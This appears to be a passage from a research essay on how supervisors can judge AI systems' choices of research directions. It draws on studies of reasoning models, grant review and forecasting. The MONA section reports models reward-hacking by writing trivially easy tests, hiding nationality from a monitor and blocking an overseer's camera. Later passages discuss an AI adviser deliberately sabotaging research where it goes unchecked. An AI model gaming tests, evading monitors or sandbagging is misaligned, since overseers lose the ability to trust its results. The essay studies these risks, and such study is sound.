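| Vote over 4 attempts | 43.7% | 51.4% |
| Vote over 16 attempts | 44.6% | 53.9% |

For QwQ, one attempt with the penalty, which kept the model on an approach a little longer, did about as well as a vote over 16 attempts without it. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, gained only one point from the penalty, from 73.8% to 74.8%, while a vote over four attempts without it reached 79.3%.

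QwQ seems to change approaches too often. Schoenfeld found the opposite problem in students, who often stayed with a bad approach until their time ran out, so "Should I try something else?" was a good question for them. Models can make the students' mistake too. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) cite a result that models lose nearly 20% in accuracy after a poor start and rarely recover. They propose that models assess a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before they start, but they haven't tested this.

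### Whether the question or the training makes the difference

The underthinking study tested advice directly by telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its score fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.4%, whereas the penalty, which changes the probabilities of words, raised it. The advice was reasonable, but the model didn't reliably act on it. Similarly, hints didn't clearly help the solver in *RLAD* until it had learned to use them.

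Training on examples of reflection can improve a model without making it better at correcting itself. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of their further reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

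Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning that stopped after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest examples scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer examples taught the models several routes to each solution. The figure for reflection excludes backtracking before the first answer, where much of the useful search in Countdown takes place.

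Rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to search well. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained this way didn't steadily improve their chances of finding the answer as they made more attempts. The paper proposes also rewarding progress along the way.

Without extra training or outside information, asking a model "is this answer right?" helps mainly when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Asking "what else could be tried?" helps when it leads to attempts that really differ and someone can recognise a successful one. Training a model on what happened when it followed its own suggestions brings larger and more consistent gains, using problems with known answers or puzzles whose solutions can be checked automatically.

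## Judging a choice of research direction before its results are known

A training program can reward a good suggestion within minutes when the problem has a known answer, but a research direction may take years to produce useful results, if it ever does. So even if a system gives good answers to "what should be tried next?", its supervisors may have no quick way to tell which answers are good and should be rewarded.

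### Late results and luck

Suppose one adviser recommends research projects that succeed 15% of the time, and another recommends projects that succeed 10% of the time. Any laboratory would want the first adviser, who produces 50% more successes on average. But if each picks 20 projects, the second adviser will do at least as well as the first about 40% of the time.

Statisticians usually want a test that mistakes equally good advisers for different ones only 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. The number of finished projects this takes from each adviser is roughly

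(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The first bracket comes from the two thresholds, the second measures the chance variation in each adviser's record, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. A group that finishes ten projects a year would need 68 years for each adviser. Larger differences take far fewer projects to detect. Telling a 20% success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 projects per adviser, and telling 30% from 10% takes about 60.

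Even a long record leaves out the directions an adviser rejected. Suppose the 15% adviser works in an easy field, where the rejected projects would have succeeded 20% of the time, and the 10% adviser works in a hard field, where the rejected projects would have succeeded only 2% of the time. The first adviser then has the better record but does harm, while the second is excellent.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) poses almost exactly this kind of question to language models. The model reads a project's goal, the hypotheses already tested and their main results, then picks which of two directions the project should pursue next. Grading that choice by results requires someone to have pursued both directions.

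Supervisors have several ways around these difficulties, and each has a weakness:

- They can wait for the outcomes. This measures what they care about, but it is slow and noisy, and a system trained on outcomes may learn to make failures look like successes.
- They can approve a choice on its reasons. This gives an immediate answer, but the answer is only as good as their own foresight, and it rewards persuasive proposals.
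- They can ask for forecasts and score them. One project can supply many forecasts, but nobody can score a forecast about a direction that nobody pursues.
- They can run small trials of rejected options. This gives some evidence about what the other direction would have yielded, but it uses up part of the budget, and a slow-starting approach may look bad in a short trial.

### Training on approval

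In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method based on approval, called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

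r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

An early step can therefore pay off because it makes a later reward easier to collect, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA removes the later rewards and maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only when the overseer expects those benefits.

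Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

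In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For one applicant, it described the same finances more negatively when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

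The third was a simple grid game in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that they could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but even with large errors, some planning distance still gave good performance without the cheating.

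These results support MONA as a way to stop a particular kind of cheating, but they are less encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to learn which research directions work. In another test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence the copy's decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences. If people learn what to try through practice, MONA blocks the most direct way for an agent to learn this from its own results.

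The researchers expect this to reduce performance in some cases. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The researchers propose the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, because developers can still detect and correct cheating in those.

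How much the agent loses depends on how the overseer judges its actions. At the cautious extreme, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, because they think judging a plan is easier than producing and executing one. The overseer could also commission a research team or open a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary might correctly bet on a high reward without mentioning that the agent had cheated.

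MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a research proposal can be a single step. An agent that learns to write proposals that overseers like receives its whole reward before anyone runs an experiment. Letting the agent explain its choice may help the overseer understand it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations can make single-step cheating more likely. Whether approval works for research directions therefore depends largely on how well people can judge them in advance.

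### How well reviewers foresee results

Grant agencies ask experts to make this judgement thousands of times a year. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels score applications, and the agency converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores produced more publications and citations. Even among applicants with similar records, grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced about 15% fewer citations.

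Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded grants with worse scores. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

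The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the narrower group, a score ten points worse was associated with 96 fewer citations on average. But Fang and colleagues' model, which predicted a grant's citations from its score, was typically off by about 600 citations. A supervisor judging one choice therefore learns almost nothing from such scores, though an agency that funds thousands of grants can benefit from them. Two earlier studies found no correlation, which is unsurprising because they were much smaller and the effect is weak.

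Citations are also an imperfect measure of good research, and every grant in these analyses received money, so nobody knows what the rejected applications would have produced. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels pick the best fifth of applications, then choose among them by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. *Research Funding* makes the case for such a modified lottery. Drawing lots would let an agency compare funded and unfunded applicants fairly, since only chance would separate them, though it wouldn't make any individual choice better.

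Review panels may be worst at judging the most exploratory proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. An unusual proposal that two of four reviewers thought outstanding, with scores of 10, 10, 4 and 3, would average 6.75 and lose to a safe proposal with four scores of 7.

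Grants differ in many ways besides the idea, such as the skill of the team. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reduced this problem by assigning ideas at random. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Nineteen got an idea from a human expert, and 24 got one from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with ones that other reviews had given the bare ideas:

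| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas' final scores were slightly lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. An overseer who approved ideas based on the initial scores would have trained a model to produce more of the kind of ideas whose scores later fell most.

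Scores given before and after the results were known also barely agreed. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Some of this is noise, since reviewers often disagree even about finished papers. But reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but whether the experiments will succeed is the main thing a supervisor wants to know. Once reviewers had the results, they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

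The study covered only prompting methods, and its AI ideas came from a model that is now old. Newer models may produce better ideas, but they may also write more convincing proposals, so the gap could shrink or grow.

### Forecasts instead of opinions

Asking reviewers for a forecast prevents them from assuming a project will succeed. Forecasts are commonly scored by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose two of ten projects succeed. A forecaster who gave every project a 20% chance scores 0.16. Another, who gave 50% to four projects, including both successes, and 0% to the rest, scores 0.10. Both expected two successes, but only the second forecast could have helped someone choose between projects, because it gave some a higher chance than others.

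Someone other than the forecaster has to pick the projects. A forecaster scored on forecasts about its own choices could pick a hopeless project, predict failure and get a nearly perfect score.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could predict which of two ideas from published papers did better on a set of benchmarks. Existing models did about as well as guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right. New methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, but the model does not seem to have relied on recognising the new method, since its accuracy depended little on whether the newer idea had won.

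Human experts also judged 45 pairs about language processing. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22, about what guessing would achieve, while the model was right on 29. On unpublished ideas, where the model couldn't have seen the results, its accuracy was 63.6%. Based on these smaller tests, the model's advantage over experts looks promising but uncertain. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a laboratory would spend on a real decision.

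Training on written reasoning removed the benefit. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% when trained only on which idea had won, and 48.0% when also trained on randomly chosen explanations it had written for correct predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports better results with explanations. Its small model scored 77.1% without giving reasons and 71.35% with them, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. In both studies, predictions were most accurate without reasons, so a supervisor who insists on judging a choice by its reasons would lose some accuracy.

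Newer models do better without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82% of them, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple bell-curve model, running the idea it ranked highest among many would give, on average, √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. The figure for the weakest of the five models was 36%.

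All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This matters for exploration, where one large success may be worth more than many small ones. The models' accuracy varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so its accuracy on the first would not have predicted its accuracy on the second. For half of the ideas, the researchers had asked for a change that would make the score worse. This may make the direction of the effect easier to guess than in ordinary research, where people intend every proposal to help.

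### Running the rejected options

Bansal and colleagues could score every forecast because they ran all the ideas. A laboratory could also run some of the directions it rejects. This would remove the unfairness to an adviser in a hard field, because each choice would be compared with its own rejected alternatives.

Luck still affects the results, however. Suppose an adviser's choices succeed 15% of the time, the rejected options would have succeeded 10% of the time, and the laboratory carries out both in full. In 78% of pairs, both fail or both succeed, so the pair doesn't favour either option. Detecting the adviser's skill would take about 690 pairs, about the same as the 680 projects needed to compare two advisers.

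Small trials help more when they produce a score, because then nearly every pair has a winner. If an adviser picks the winner 77% of the time, as Wen and colleagues' model did, about 25 pairs are enough to distinguish it from guessing. At 64%, it takes about 100 pairs, more than twice as many as Wen and colleagues gave the experts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had such scores from 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They asked a model to choose three of 16 possible changes and used the scores to calculate how much it lost by missing the best one. This loss fell by 58% on average when the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

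The records also improved the model's ranking of all the options. In one setting, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.61 with brief reasoning, 0.65 with as much reasoning as possible, and 0.89 with brief reasoning and the records. For these choices, the records helped far more than extra reasoning, which favours the view that people learn what to try through practice. But collecting the records took more than 171,000 hours on powerful processors, or about 65 hours per experiment.

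Results from one setting can also mislead in another. Several language-model projects had benefited from changes related to Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training. A simple program that looked up similar experiments therefore predicted that such a change would improve the score of a project called Nanochat by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made its score worse by 0.036. The language model predicted this result almost exactly without any records of earlier experiments. A small trial of a rejected direction can mislead in the same way if the full project would start from a different setup.

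*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing experiments by how much computing the experiments use. Each model designs experiments one after another, and the same coding agent runs them for every model. A model that reaches a human expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as good. On eight open-ended tasks, the best models' advantage on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that continued, the advantage would grow 16-fold in a year, though the estimate's uncertainty allows anything from about 5-fold to 130-fold.

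The problem in each TasteVal task is fixed, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth studying. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that decision by asking agents for small experiments inspired by recent papers. The agents were better at taking a paper's obvious next steps than at going beyond it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed less obvious experiments more often. They also set stricter tests for their experiments, which passed less often. A supervisor who rewarded a high pass rate would push these models back towards obvious experiments.

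### Judging the adviser as well as the advice

A supervisor who can't tell whether a particular direction is good may still have reasons to trust whoever suggested it. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work came about. For a string theory textbook, the first could mean reading it and checking its claims, and the second could mean looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review. People usually combine the two, as when a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing one.

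For research directions, reading the proposal is output-focused, and looking at the adviser's training and earlier choices is process-focused. Carlsmith describes a way to use such a record as evidence about cases people can't check. If people can grade problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success is some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. Supervisors could similarly train an adviser on experiments that take an hour, test it on ones that take a week, and use the result to decide how far to trust it about projects that take a year.

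Carlsmith also divides research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number improves. In what he calls normal science, the questions are fuzzier, including which new experiment would be productive, but people can check their ideas against data or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or plans for AI systems that don't exist yet, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because scientists have a good record of evaluating normal science. He hopes that large amounts of it would produce better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

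That record mostly concerns findings, which other scientists can test for years afterwards. The grant scores and the ratings of bare ideas concern plans, where the record is much weaker. An automated researcher could run experiments that people can check very well and still choose the wrong ones.

Evidence about the adviser's process also fails if the adviser is trying to deceive its supervisors. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that behave well where people can check them and sabotage or withhold good work elsewhere. An adviser could easily do this when choosing research directions. If it deliberately lowered its success rate from 15% to 10%, supervisors who looked only at results would need hundreds of finished projects to tell sabotage from bad luck.

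If the adviser is honest, a supervisor who couldn't have chosen a research direction can often judge part of the choice. Fang and colleagues note that people generally agree reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. A supervisor can also ask the adviser what would count as failure, and stop the project if that happens. Neither requires knowing which of two sound directions is better. Even experts did no better than guessing at that in Wen and colleagues' test.

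Breaking the judgement into small questions may not help much if nobody involved has the necessary knowledge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the workers divided up the task and AI systems debated the arguments. Christiano's requirement that an evaluator know whatever the proposer knows raises the same difficulty.

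A supervisor can check an adviser's record without sharing its knowledge, just as someone who can't forecast the weather can count how often it rained when the forecast said it would. The supervisor could identify a good adviser by checking its choices on twenty-five pairs of experiments with known results, even without understanding the experiments. Such pairs are very rare for research directions that take years, because few laboratories have the resources to pursue the direction they turned down.
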